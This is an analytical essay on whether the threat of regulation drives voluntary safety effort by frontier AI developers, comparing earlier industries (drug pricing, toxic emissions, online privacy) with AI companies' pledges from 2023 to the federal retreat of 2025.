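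Safety effort can fall only if firms can reverse it or must renew it. Glachant's condition for keeping an agreement covers the first case. A firm that signed when a law looked likely will compare costs again later, and if the expected cost of the law has halved, the same agreement may no longer be worth keeping. The firm can repeat this comparison at any time for a revocable pledge, such as a promise to pause development above some level of risk.

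Developers also have to repeat much of their safety effort for each model. A developer can't recover the money it spent testing its last model, but it can decide again how many weeks to test the next one, whether to invite outside evaluators and how much to publish. This effort can therefore shrink from one model to the next without any developer breaking a promise.

Rivalry can turn a gradual fall in the threat into a sudden collapse of effort. The table extends Dawson and Segerson's first example to five firms, which must together cut 10 units to avoid the tax, and makes the tax uncertain. This extension is only an illustration and is not in their paper.

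| Chance of the tax if the industry misses the target | Most a firm would give up to avoid it | Firms needed | Cut by each participating firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $36 | 2 | 5 units |
| 50% | $18 | 3 | 3.3 units |
| 25% | $9 | 4 | 2.5 units |
| 10% | $3.60 | more than 5 | none |

As the chance of a tax falls from 100% to 25%, the industry can still cut 10 units, but more firms have to share the cost. At 10% the agreement fails, because even an equal split among all five would cost each firm $4, more than the $3.60 it expects to save. The agreement could also fail much earlier if the two original participants withdrew before a third had joined, because no firm would start again alone.

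A growing list of signatories may therefore mean that the threat is weakening, provided the regulator keeps asking for the same total effort. But a regulator with less leverage might ask for less, and effort would then decline gradually, as in Segerson and Miceli's bargaining model.

### Four predictions and their rivals

If the threat of regulation drives voluntary safety effort, four predictions should match what frontier developers have done. Five other influences could produce some of the same patterns: competition, more capable models, incidents, changes in how outsiders measure safety, and legally required work that observers mistake for voluntary effort.

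If the theory is right, voluntary safety effort should change after the threat of regulation changes, though effort that a developer renews only with each release should not change until the next one. Whether effort rises or falls depends on the starting point, since a falling threat can also raise effort in Lyon and Maxwell's model.

When safety effort drops after a bill dies, the main rival explanation is competition, because a developer may also shorten testing in response to another company's strong release in the same months. When effort rises, incidents and more capable models are the more serious alternative explanations, because they can alarm legislators and developers at once. Measured effort can also change when actual effort has not, for instance when an index adds a criterion that few companies meet. Developers that seem to react to a threat may be preparing for a law that has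 already passed. The most useful evidence comes from changes in the threat of regulation that had little to do with AI or the developers' lobbying, such as an election that voters decided on other issues.

The more a law would cost a company, the more effort the company should make while the law is pending. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and firms reduced their releases when membership increased. But members of these groups are also customers and neighbours, so firms may have been responding to them directly rather than to the threat of regulation.

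In AI, the companies most exposed to the threat of regulation tend to be the largest. They may also have the most capable models, face the closest scrutiny after an incident and publish the most, so they could appear more careful even if no bill existed. Some already have legal duties that smaller firms do not. Competition could raise or lower their safety effort, since a market leader can more easily withstand a delay but has more to lose from one. A fairer test would compare developers just above and just below the size at which a pending bill would apply. Signalling could still distort the results, because a company with low costs has a reason to hold back on voluntary effort.

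The theory predicts that when the threat of regulation recedes, developers will weaken their promises before they cut security or other effort that is hard to reverse. This prediction is the easiest to confirm and probably the least informative, since a company under any kind of pressure will change what is easiest to change. Competition could make it drop a promise to pause. More capable models could make an old threshold unworkable, and an incident could show that a safeguard was badly designed. A developer might also delete a promise because a law now requires the same thing.

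Measurement also favours the prediction, because anyone can compare two versions of a published policy but few outsiders can see a security budget. Knowing which pledges developers drop would be more informative. If competition is the cause, they should drop the ones that slow them down. If they made the pledges because of the threat of regulation, they should also drop those that took little time but helped them deal with legislators, such as regular reports to a government body.

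The theory predicts that a developer that still faces possible rules in Europe or California will keep up the effort that might influence those rules, even after the federal government loses interest in regulating. It is hard to distinguish the effect of possible rules from that of existing laws, because a developer that has to follow a procedure in one place may apply it worldwide to avoid the cost of running two.

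*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which weak requirements that apply only to companies adapting a general-purpose AI for a particular use make the final product less safe than no regulation would. If safety declines after such a law passes, the cause may therefore be the law's design rather than a weaker threat of further rules.

Regions differ in other respects too. A developer may face weaker competition in one market, keep its most capable model out of another, or respond to an incident that drew attention in only one country. Regulators may also ask for different disclosures, which makes effort look greater where companies have to report more of it. The cleanest test would use a safety measure that no jurisdiction requires but a pending bill would, in a place where the developer sells the same model as everywhere else.

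## Earlier industries in which the threat rose and fell

Economists have looked for preemptive self-regulation in industries where the threat of regulation varied by year, state or firm. The three most useful cases here are from the United States in the 1990s and early 2000s, and concern drug prices, factory pollution and websites' handling of personal information.

### Drug prices under the Clinton health plan

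In 1993 the US government seemed likely to curb drug prices, but by the end of 1994 the threat had passed. *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006) uses this period to test whether drug companies restrain themselves when they fear regulation. The period suits the test because President Clinton's health plan gained and then lost support for many reasons, so the companies' own conduct is unlikely to explain the change in the threat.

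Health reform was a main issue in the 1992 presidential campaign, and in January 1993 Hillary Clinton became head of the task force drafting a plan. Leaks that spring suggested the plan would include price controls. Over the year in which the plan took shape, drug company shares fell by more than 40% relative to the market on one measure. The plan that went to Congress in September left out price controls, but it would have made Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for the elderly, the world's largest buyer of drugs, with the power to negotiate discounts. The plan's prospects peaked in October 1993, and Congress shelved it in September 1994.

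Merck promised in 1990 not to raise its prices faster than inflation, but no other large company followed at first. By March 1993, nine companies had made such a pledge, and during that year the number rose to 18 of the 23 companies in the study. No company could expect to avert controls alone, since, according to the industry's trade association, it took more than 20 companies to account for three quarters of sales. In March the association asked the Justice Department to exempt a joint pledge from antitrust law, so that it could require independent audits and deal with companies that broke their word. It called the measure temporary and said it would end if Clinton's plan passed, but did not say what would happen if the plan failed. The department refused on 1 October 1993.

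Ellison and Wolfram measured each company's exposure to price control in two ways. The first was the average time left on its patents, weighted by sales, because a company with many years of protected sales ahead has more reason to give up some profit now. Across companies it averaged 5.7 years and ranged from 0.4 at Marion Merrell Dow to 20 at Amgen. The second was the share of sales that came from types of drugs taken mostly by the elderly, since Medicare gave the government an easy way to influence those prices. That share averaged 36% and ranged from zero to 100%. The two measures were almost uncorrelated.

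They then examined the list prices of 106 top-selling drugs from 1989 to 1996, in six-month steps. In the six months to October 1993, while the Justice Department was considering the request, just over half of all price changes (82 of 162) were between 4.15% and 4.25%. Price changes clustered less tightly in every other period. The companies had apparently settled on 4.2% without waiting for permission to coordinate.

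It is unclear why the companies chose 4.2%. They had pledged to keep to inflation, but consumer prices had not risen by more than 4.0% in any twelve months since July 1991. The only relevant match Ellison and Wolfram could find was the increase in drug producers' own prices in 1992. If that was the source, the companies were promising to raise prices about as fast as the industry had the year before.

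Companies that sold more drugs to the elderly were more likely to limit price increases to 4.2% when they would otherwise have raised prices further, although this result was significant only at the 10% level. Time left on patents made no clear difference. Ellison and Wolfram ran a similar test on 1992, with a wider band around 4.2%, and found that companies with more elderly customers were less likely to stay within the band. The 1993 result therefore does not simply reflect how these companies usually set prices.

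Companies with more time left on their patents may have turned to political spending instead. The more time a company had left, the more it increased spending by its political action committee, the fund through which it gives money to candidates. The correlation was 0.80, but it falls to about 0.5 without Amgen, which had both the most time left and the largest increase. The companies may have treated donations and restraint as alternatives, as the firm in Glachant's model can either lobby against a law or agree to act.

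The evidence of restraint is weaker in the prices that buyers actually paid, which were usually below the list price. Ellison and Wolfram had these prices for nearly all prescription antibiotics. The standard deviation of the price changes fell from between 8.2 and 8.7 percentage points in 1991 and 1992 to 5.8 in the six months to October 1993. But it was already 5.8 in the six months to April 1993, and there was no sharp cluster like the one at 4.2%. The companies may have cared mostly about appearances, since list prices are public. Or they may have tried to limit what buyers paid but found this difficult with thousands of negotiated discounts.

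Drug prices after the plan failed are harder to reconcile with the theory. A company can raise its prices again at any time, so if fear of regulation was holding them down, they should have risen faster once the fear had gone. Ellison and Wolfram found little evidence that the most affected companies raised their prices faster. The prices buyers paid for antibiotics fell slightly on average in each of the five half-years from October 1993 to April 1996. The blogger afrakt, in *Even the consideration of drug price controls reduces prices*, reads the study's chart as showing that broad measures of drug prices rose at close to the general rate of inflation from 1993 to 1996. On that reading, price restraint continued for about two years after the threat ended.

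The companies may have expected price control to return to the agenda. Or something other than the threat, such as harder bargaining by large buyers, may have been slowing price increases all along. Ellison and Wolfram accept that structural changes or shifts in demand could explain the industry-wide slowdown, but these would not explain why so many companies chose the same increase in the same six months. The threat therefore explains the coordinated pledge better than the general path of prices.

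The threat may also have discouraged investment. Around the time of the debate, growth in the companies' research spending slowed more than growth in their sales, perhaps because they expected controls on future drugs. That would be a drawback of the threat rather than a form of self-restraint.

Ellison and Wolfram summarise some further evidence from credit cards and heating oil. The economist Victor Stango found that larger card issuers were more likely to cut their interest rates after legislators threatened to cap them. When one issuer announced a cut, its competitors' share prices rose along with its own, as would be expected if the cut made a law less likely and so benefited every issuer. In the late 1970s, large American oil producers were more likely to lower the price of home heating oil, relative to what they charged electric utilities, when television news covered the oil crisis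 heavily.

### Toxic emissions and the 33/50 programme

For toxic chemicals, the main evidence comes from a comparison of American states by Maxwell and colleagues, who used membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. Releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1988 and 1992, and they fell faster in states where these groups had more members. But statewide totals cannot show which companies made the cuts, and part of the decline may be due to a federal programme that began in 1991.

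Under that programme, called 33/50, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined. Companies that joined had to file a plan for reducing emissions, but nobody could enforce the targets. Between 1990 and 1996 participants cut their releases by 59.3%, compared with 42.9% for companies that stayed out.

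This comparison does not show that the programme worked, because companies that were going to cut emissions anyway may have been more willing to sign up. Some of the reduction was also compulsory, since two of the chemicals were due to be phased out under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Without those two, the decline among all reporting companies was about 45% instead of 52%.

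In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) tried to separate the programme's effect from these influences. They followed 319 manufacturers and 1,257 of their plants from 1989 to 1995. They first estimated which companies were likely to join, then used this estimate to correct for unseen differences between companies that joined and those that did not.

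Companies that had faced enforcement action from regulators in 1989 or 1990 were about 12 percentage points more likely to join, in a sample where roughly half joined. Companies were also more likely to join if they operated in states where the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had more members. They released less in those states whether or not they joined. On average, 10% more members was associated with about 3% lower emissions.

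Innes and Sam interpret the Sierra Club result as evidence that companies were trying to preempt regulation. As in the state-level test, the result could instead reflect pressure from environmentalists as customers or neighbours. Customer pressure seems a poor explanation, because companies that sold directly to consumers were no more likely than other companies to join or to cut emissions. In one version of the analysis, however, companies were more likely to join if their industry was a target for boycotts. Pressure from neighbours also remains possible.

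The estimated reduction in emissions from joining reached more than 45% of participants' average 1990 emissions by 1995, and 70% to 85% of it came in 1992, the programme's first full year. The early cuts lasted, but membership added little after that. Companies may have bought equipment or changed a production process once, or they may have made only the cheapest cuts.

By 1995 participants' plants were also receiving an estimated 26% to 37% fewer inspections than they otherwise would have, and were 44% less likely to face enforcement action, although the EPA had officially called participation "enforcement neutral". These inspections enforced existing laws, so a company could have joined to get easier treatment under current rules rather than to preempt new ones.

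Economists disagree about how well the programme worked. An earlier study by Khanna and Damon put the reduction at less than 19%, and Vidovic and Khanna later argued that the effect disappears after accounting for changes that affected all companies. Innes and Sam also accounted for such changes, in a broader range of manufacturing firms, and still found a large effect. In their sample, participants had cut releases by 18.5% between 1988 and 1990, while non-participants had cut theirs by 35.5%. This counts against critics' suspicion that companies joined because they had already made most of the required cuts by 1990.

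### Privacy on the early internet

Online privacy resembles frontier AI more closely than drugs or chemicals do, because it involved a young technology industry whose conduct was hard to see from outside. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, began encouraging websites to offer privacy protections in 1995. Figures in a statement on the FTC's website suggest that sites responded quickly. The commission's own survey, reported to Congress in 1998, found that only 14% of commercial sites posted any statement about how they used information. In March 1999, a survey by Mary Culnan, a business professor at Georgetown University, found that 65.7% did.

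The two surveys may have used different samples, so some of the increase may not be real. The sites also promised little in their new statements. Only 12% of the sites that collected personal information covered all four basic practices the commission wanted: telling visitors about data collection, giving them a choice, letting them see their own data and keeping it secure.

In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, modest action by a whole industry was enough to reduce support for a law. Privacy statements were also modest and increasingly common, but they did not satisfy the Federal Trade Commission, which concluded in a 2000 report to Congress that legislation was necessary.

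Congress did not pass the general privacy law that the commission had asked for. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011) reviewed the industry's programmes from 1997 to 2007, including the Individual Reference Services Group, the Online Privacy Alliance and the Privacy Leadership Initiative. Most of the self-regulatory organisations from those years had disappeared by 2011. Dixon, who runs the World Privacy Forum, which published the review, said that such efforts were "erected quickly and have faded after regulatory threats fade".

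That is almost exactly what the theory predicts, but the evidence for it is thin. A count of organisations does not show how websites treated their visitors' data. The World Privacy Forum treats an organisation's disappearance as a failure, although a group may also close because it has merged or finished its work. The review covers programmes that its authors consider failures, and it does not compare them with similar programmes that faced a steady threat.

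A March 2002 survey by the Progress and Freedom Foundation (2002), a Washington think tank, gives a more favourable picture. The think tank designed it to be comparable with the commission's 2000 survey. Among the 100 most popular sites, the share that collected personal information fell from 96% to 84%, according to Internet News' *Study* (2002). The share that used third-party cookies, small files that let outside companies track visitors, fell from 78% to 48%. CRN's *Study* reported that nearly a quarter of sites had adopted P3P, a technology that communicated a site's privacy practices automatically, but described the overall improvement as steady and "not significantly" large.

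Those who welcomed these results had an interest in them. The Associated Press described the think tank as an opponent of new privacy laws. The Privacy Leadership Initiative (2002), one of the industry's programmes, said the survey confirmed that businesses were "getting the message". The survey also appeared less than two years after the commission had asked for a law, too soon to show whether the improvement would last. Websites may therefore have improved their practices while a law seemed likely, and the industry may have let its organisations lapse later, when a law no longer seemed likely.

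### What carries over to frontier AI

The table compares the three cases with the four predictions for AI developers.

| Prediction | Drug prices | Toxic emissions | Online privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort changes after the threat does | Supported when the threat rose, but prices did not rebound when it fell | Early response to the programme, but no clear fall in the threat to test | Supported when the threat rose; evidence conflicts on what followed |
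| More exposed firms make more effort | Weak support, on one of two measures | Supported for companies already under scrutiny | No evidence by company |
| Promises weaken before effort that is hard to reverse | Not supported: companies could easily have raised prices faster but did not | Cuts lasted, but the threat did not clearly fall | Possible: most organisations closed, but the survey of practices ends in 2002 |
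| Effort lasts where a threat remains | No regional comparison | Indirect support from states with larger environmental groups | No regional comparison |

There is better evidence on how companies respond when the threat of regulation grows than when it recedes. Only the drug study closely follows the same companies through both, and their restraint continued after the threat receded. If AI developers had also kept up their safety effort after the federal retreat of 2025, that would not show that the threat had never mattered, because habit, other pressures or the expectation of a new threat could have sustained the effort.

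Researchers could also measure these companies' behavior far more easily than they can measure AI safety effort. Prices are numbers, and federal law required factories to report their toxic releases, but no comparable data series exists for how thoroughly AI developers test their models or protect their weights. The drug companies coordinated most visibly on published list prices, so a test that relies on published safety frameworks could find a strong response to the threat even if developers had changed little in practice.

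The number of companies also matters. Innes and Sam could compare hundreds of manufacturers, but frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, so a single company can determine the result, as Amgen nearly did for political spending. A small group should find it easier to coordinate than drug companies did, although an agreement among competitors to delay their models could also raise antitrust concerns.

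Much of the restraint in these cases required little sacrifice. A drug company that kept its price increases to 4.2% was still raising its prices, and a privacy statement takes little effort to write. Charging less for a drug also doesn't drive customers away, whereas delaying a model might. A threat strong enough to produce a price pledge may therefore be too weak to make a developer delay the release of a frontier model.

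## The pledges of 2023 and 2024, made while rules were being drafted

Frontier developers made their first joint safety pledges in July 2023, when the White House was preparing an executive order and Congress had begun to discuss a law. The drug companies had likewise made their price pledges while a task force was still drafting the Clinton health plan. Over the next fourteen months, the AI companies promised more and the proposed rules became more specific, until California's legislature sent the governor a bill that would have made safety frameworks compulsory.

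### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments. They promised to test their models for dangers, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The remaining commitments were to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, study risks to society such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

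The companies pledged that their testing, which the industry calls red-teaming, would give significant attention to whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon and whether it could copy itself. But the commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, so the companies did not have to run new tests on the products they were already selling. GovAI also noted that the text did not explain how test results would affect the decision to release a model.

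The White House linked the pledges to future law in the document that set them out. *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and says that the companies intend to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. On the day of the announcement, Biden (2023), in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, said that managing the risks would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight", and promised executive action within weeks. In an interview carried by Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said that the government would use "every lever" to enforce the pledges but that "we do need legislation". The article pointed out that the White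 House had no clear way to make a company keep its pledges.

OpenAI also connected the commitments to lawmaking. In *Moving AI governance forward*, Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, said that policymakers around the world were considering new laws for highly capable AI and that the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices to that ongoing discussion".

This bargain differed from the one in Segerson and Miceli's model, in which a firm agrees to act because the agreement prevents legislation. The White House accepted the pledges but announced at the same time that it would go on to seek binding rules. A company could still hope to influence what those rules contained, and Makanju's statement fits that aim better than the aim of preventing a law.

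Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as "an important bridge to government action" and said again that an executive order was coming. Apple joined in July 2024.

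### An industry body, five days later

On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. In a joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised research on AI safety, a public library of tests for frontier models, and secure ways for companies and governments to share information about risks. Members had to show a "strong commitment to frontier model safety", but the announcement set no penalty for members that did not.

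The Forum's founders wrote that governments and industry agreed on the need for "appropriate guardrails", and they did not present the Forum as an alternative to law. OpenAI said the Forum would not lobby on regulation, according to Tech Monitor. But Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, thought it might be "the first true A.I. lobby", and PYMNTS's *Big Tech’s ‘Frontier Model Forum’ Tackles ‘Responsible AI’* relayed complaints that the companies wanted to avoid stronger government rules.

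Zakrzewski and Tiku reported in *AI companies form new safety body, while Congress plays catch up* that lawmakers were in the early stages of drafting a framework and that even the EU's more advanced proposal was years from taking effect. The Forum bound its members to very little, and founding it is the kind of small effort that Lyon and Maxwell's model allows when the threat of regulation is remote. Its membership was also narrow, which by Malhotra and colleagues' findings would limit its political value. Amazon, Meta and Inflection had signed the White House commitments but did not join the Forum at first. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

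### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) reported that it "codifies" the July commitments, but it codified only some of them. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct companies for national security, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. Until officials settled on a definition, the requirement applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that California later used in SB 53.

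In July the companies had promised only to "work toward" sharing information with governments, so the order turned a vague pledge into a firm requirement. It did not require a model to pass any test before release, and it left bug bounties and most of the other July promises voluntary. *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, an Associated Press story published by PBS, noted that Congress would probably have to add to the order. Presidents can also revoke executive orders, and Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025.

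If the companies signed the July pledges to prevent binding rules, they failed within fifteen weeks. They did better if they hoped for mild rules, since the order mostly required them to report on work they had already agreed to do. But the same White House negotiated the pledges and wrote the order, so the companies' strategy may have had nothing to do with the similarity between the two.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

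Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked six leading companies to publish their safety policies, and it issued a list of 42 recommended practices the same day they did. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared the policies with the list. Anthropic's policies scored 82%, those of Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI's 74%, Amazon's 58% and Meta's 48%. Only Anthropic had published what is now called a safety framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said theirs were in preparation, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's.

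Publishing such a framework became the central promise of the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Mistral of France, Zhipu of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Besides making promises about intolerable risks, they agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and reaffirmed practices that closely follow the eight White House commitments.

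Binding rules were much closer by the time of the Seoul summit. That same week, the EU's member states gave the AI Act final approval and the California Senate passed SB 1047. Yet the Seoul text, unlike the White House document, has no clause that keeps the promises in force until regulation replaces them. It also lets a company change its approach as the science develops, provided it explains the change publicly, so companies could revoke the pledge under its own terms.

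Three leading developers had already published safety frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit in May 2024. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind a few days before the summit. For these three, the Seoul commitments mostly confirmed existing policy. Companies such as Amazon, Meta and xAI had no framework yet, so they were committing to something new.

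### SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut its model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. The protocol was in substance a safety framework, so the bill would have let the state enforce roughly what companies promised in Seoul.

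In July 2024 Anthropic asked California lawmakers to amend the bill, arguing that the state should hold developers responsible for disasters rather than prescribe safety practices in advance. Lawmakers accepted many of its requests, dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. In August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

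Amodei used the voluntary frameworks to argue for the law. He wrote that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all adopted one but other companies had not, and that nothing stopped a developer from misleading the public about its framework or its test results. Requiring companies to have a framework and be honest about it would therefore add little burden for careful companies, and it would stop less careful rivals from free-riding.

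OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener the same week. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because it affected national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Congress had no comparable bill close to passing. Whatever Kwon intended, California would have given up a likely law for an unlikely one if it had accepted his argument, and the overall threat of regulation would have fallen.

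Wiener replied that his bill only required large developers to do what they had already promised. He used the companies' voluntary effort as evidence that compliance would be easy, as did Amodei. By August 2024, the frameworks were therefore at least as useful to the bill's supporters as to its opponents.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that rules based on a model's size and cost could create a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that California might well have to act alone if Congress did not act, so the veto reduced the threat of regulation but did not end it.

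### How far the companies kept their word

The most detailed check on the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored all sixteen signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For red-teaming, for example, a company could earn one point for testing its models internally, one for using outside testers and one for covering every danger listed in the commitments. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

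The average score was about 53%, or 52% in the abstract published with the conference proceedings. OpenAI did best at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which had signed last, scored 13%.

Wang and colleagues used evidence published up to 31 December 2024, so the scores describe conduct before the federal retreat, although the paper came out well into that retreat, in October 2025. The cutoff came three months after the veto of SB 1047 and eight weeks after the election of a president who had vowed to repeal Biden's order, so some companies may already have expected less regulation. But most of the documents that earned points date from the two years in which the threat of regulation was generally rising. The scores therefore show roughly how much public evidence of effort that threat and the other influences on these companies had together produced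 by the end of 2024.

The table separates the first signatories from those that joined in September 2023. The averages for the two groups are calculated from the study's score for each company. The last column also includes Apple.

| Commitment | Signed July 2023 (7 companies) | Signed September 2023 (8 companies) | All 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 57% | 21% | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks | 75% | 38% | 53% |
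| Security of model weights | 38% | 0% or 13% | 17% or 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 71% | 6% | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 76% | 61% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 71% | 41% | 55% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 43% | 33% | 35% |

The row on model weights has two sets of figures because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir. Its abstract gives an average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero, and the text includes Palantir among the eleven. The detailed scores give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Either way, no commitment has a lower average. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences to possible thieves. Some signatories also build few models of their own and have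 little to protect.

The high score for marking content is also unreliable. Half of the companies make no models that produce audio or images, and most of that half received full marks because the commitment did not apply to them.

Overall, the July signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%. Inflection was the exception in the July group, at 37%. The other six July signatories, which made up the entire Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024, had the highest scores in the study. The date of signing therefore probably matters less than the kind of company. These six were among the developers most exposed to a law on frontier models, but also among the richest, and they had the most to report. Wang and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that the commitments suited what the first signatories already did.

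Companies could also meet their commitments with little effort. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first pledges, quotes the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who found that most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. He said that OpenAI's rewards for reporting flaws did not cover flaws in its models, and that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether a model could copy itself. The article also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into a single week. The threat of regulation was close to its highest point of the period that month, when the Seoul summit took place, but it evidently did not stop OpenAI from rushing tests to suit its release schedule.

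### Did the pledges record effort or cause it?

Several observers doubted from the start that the White House commitments would change much. The law firm Slaughter and May said in July 2023 that the companies would be red-teaming their models before release anyway. WilmerHale, another law firm, made the same point in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), calling red-teaming a practice "in which many AI companies already engage". OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published four months before the pledges, had described months of testing by outside experts.

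The scores cannot show whether the pledge changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues counted anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a test from that spring could earn the same point as one the pledge had prompted. They did not score the companies before July 2023 and had no comparison group of similar developers that never signed. They recommend, among other things, that companies report after six months on what they have done, partly to make clear what they would not have done otherwise.

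The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body for testing advanced models, are harder to explain as existing plans. Neither company could have planned them in July 2023, because the Commerce Department created the institute only after Biden's order. The agreements gave the institute access to the companies' models, and these two companies were the only ones to earn a point for sharing information with government. No law required them to sign. Fear of stricter rules may have persuaded them, but so may the prospect of free expert testing. The other fourteen signatories faced the same federal government without earning the point, which suggests that fear of regulation alone does not explain the agreements.

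For red-teaming and the earliest frameworks, the rival reading, that the pledges described existing work, is stronger. It does not rule out some influence from the threat of regulation, since developers could see rules coming before the White House called them in. The EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and a company that expected regulation might have started testing early for that reason. A pledge that merely describes existing work can also preempt a law if it reassures voters and legislators who did not know about the work. In that case, the threat would have affected companies' announcements more than their safety work.

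After Trump won the November 2024 election, observers disagreed about what would happen to companies' voluntary safety efforts once the pressure was gone. In FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected companies to face less federal pressure and safety to become less of a priority. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies would probably keep investing in many of the same areas. FedScoop also asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep their commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and OpenAI said it was committed to working with the new administration.

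## The federal retreat of 2025 and what developers did

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 Biden-era actions he cancelled in a single order, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The stated reasons concern inflation, border policy, climate policy and diversity programmes, and AI appears only in the title of Executive Order 14110.

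The revocation is useful for testing the theory because developers' conduct probably did little to cause it. AI policy is unlikely to have decided the 2024 election, and Trump was undoing much of his predecessor's other work at the same time. But developers may have begun to adjust as soon as he won in November.

### How the federal threat fell

By January 2025, federal agencies had largely finished the studies that Biden's order required. According to Fortune (2025), the one major piece remaining was the reporting requirement for developers of the most powerful models. After that requirement ended on 20 January, any developer that reported a large training run would be doing so voluntarily rather than to comply with a federal rule.

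Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), followed on 23 January and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told officials to look for anything done under Biden's order that might obstruct this policy, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind it as appropriate. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The new order placed no safety duties on developers.

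Vice President JD Vance took the same position at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February. He said he had not come "to talk about AI safety", the subject of the first summit, but about "AI opportunity", according to The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) also quotes his hope for a "deregulatory flavor" at the conference. More than 60 countries, including China, signed a joint statement calling for AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy, but the United States did not sign it.

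The speech changed no rules, but it made a federal safety law look less likely. It may also have weakened the threat of European regulation a little. Vance complained that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, defended the need for safety but promised to cut red tape (Associated Press, 2025).

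The Paris summit was also the deadline for the safety frameworks promised in Seoul. Later in 2025, eight signatories had still not published one. The federal retreat does not fully explain this, because the eight included Chinese companies, which had little reason to fear an American safety law even before the retreat.

On 3 June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The department also told it to guard against "burdensome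 and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Developers therefore had a reason to stay on good terms with the centre even if they no longer feared a federal law.

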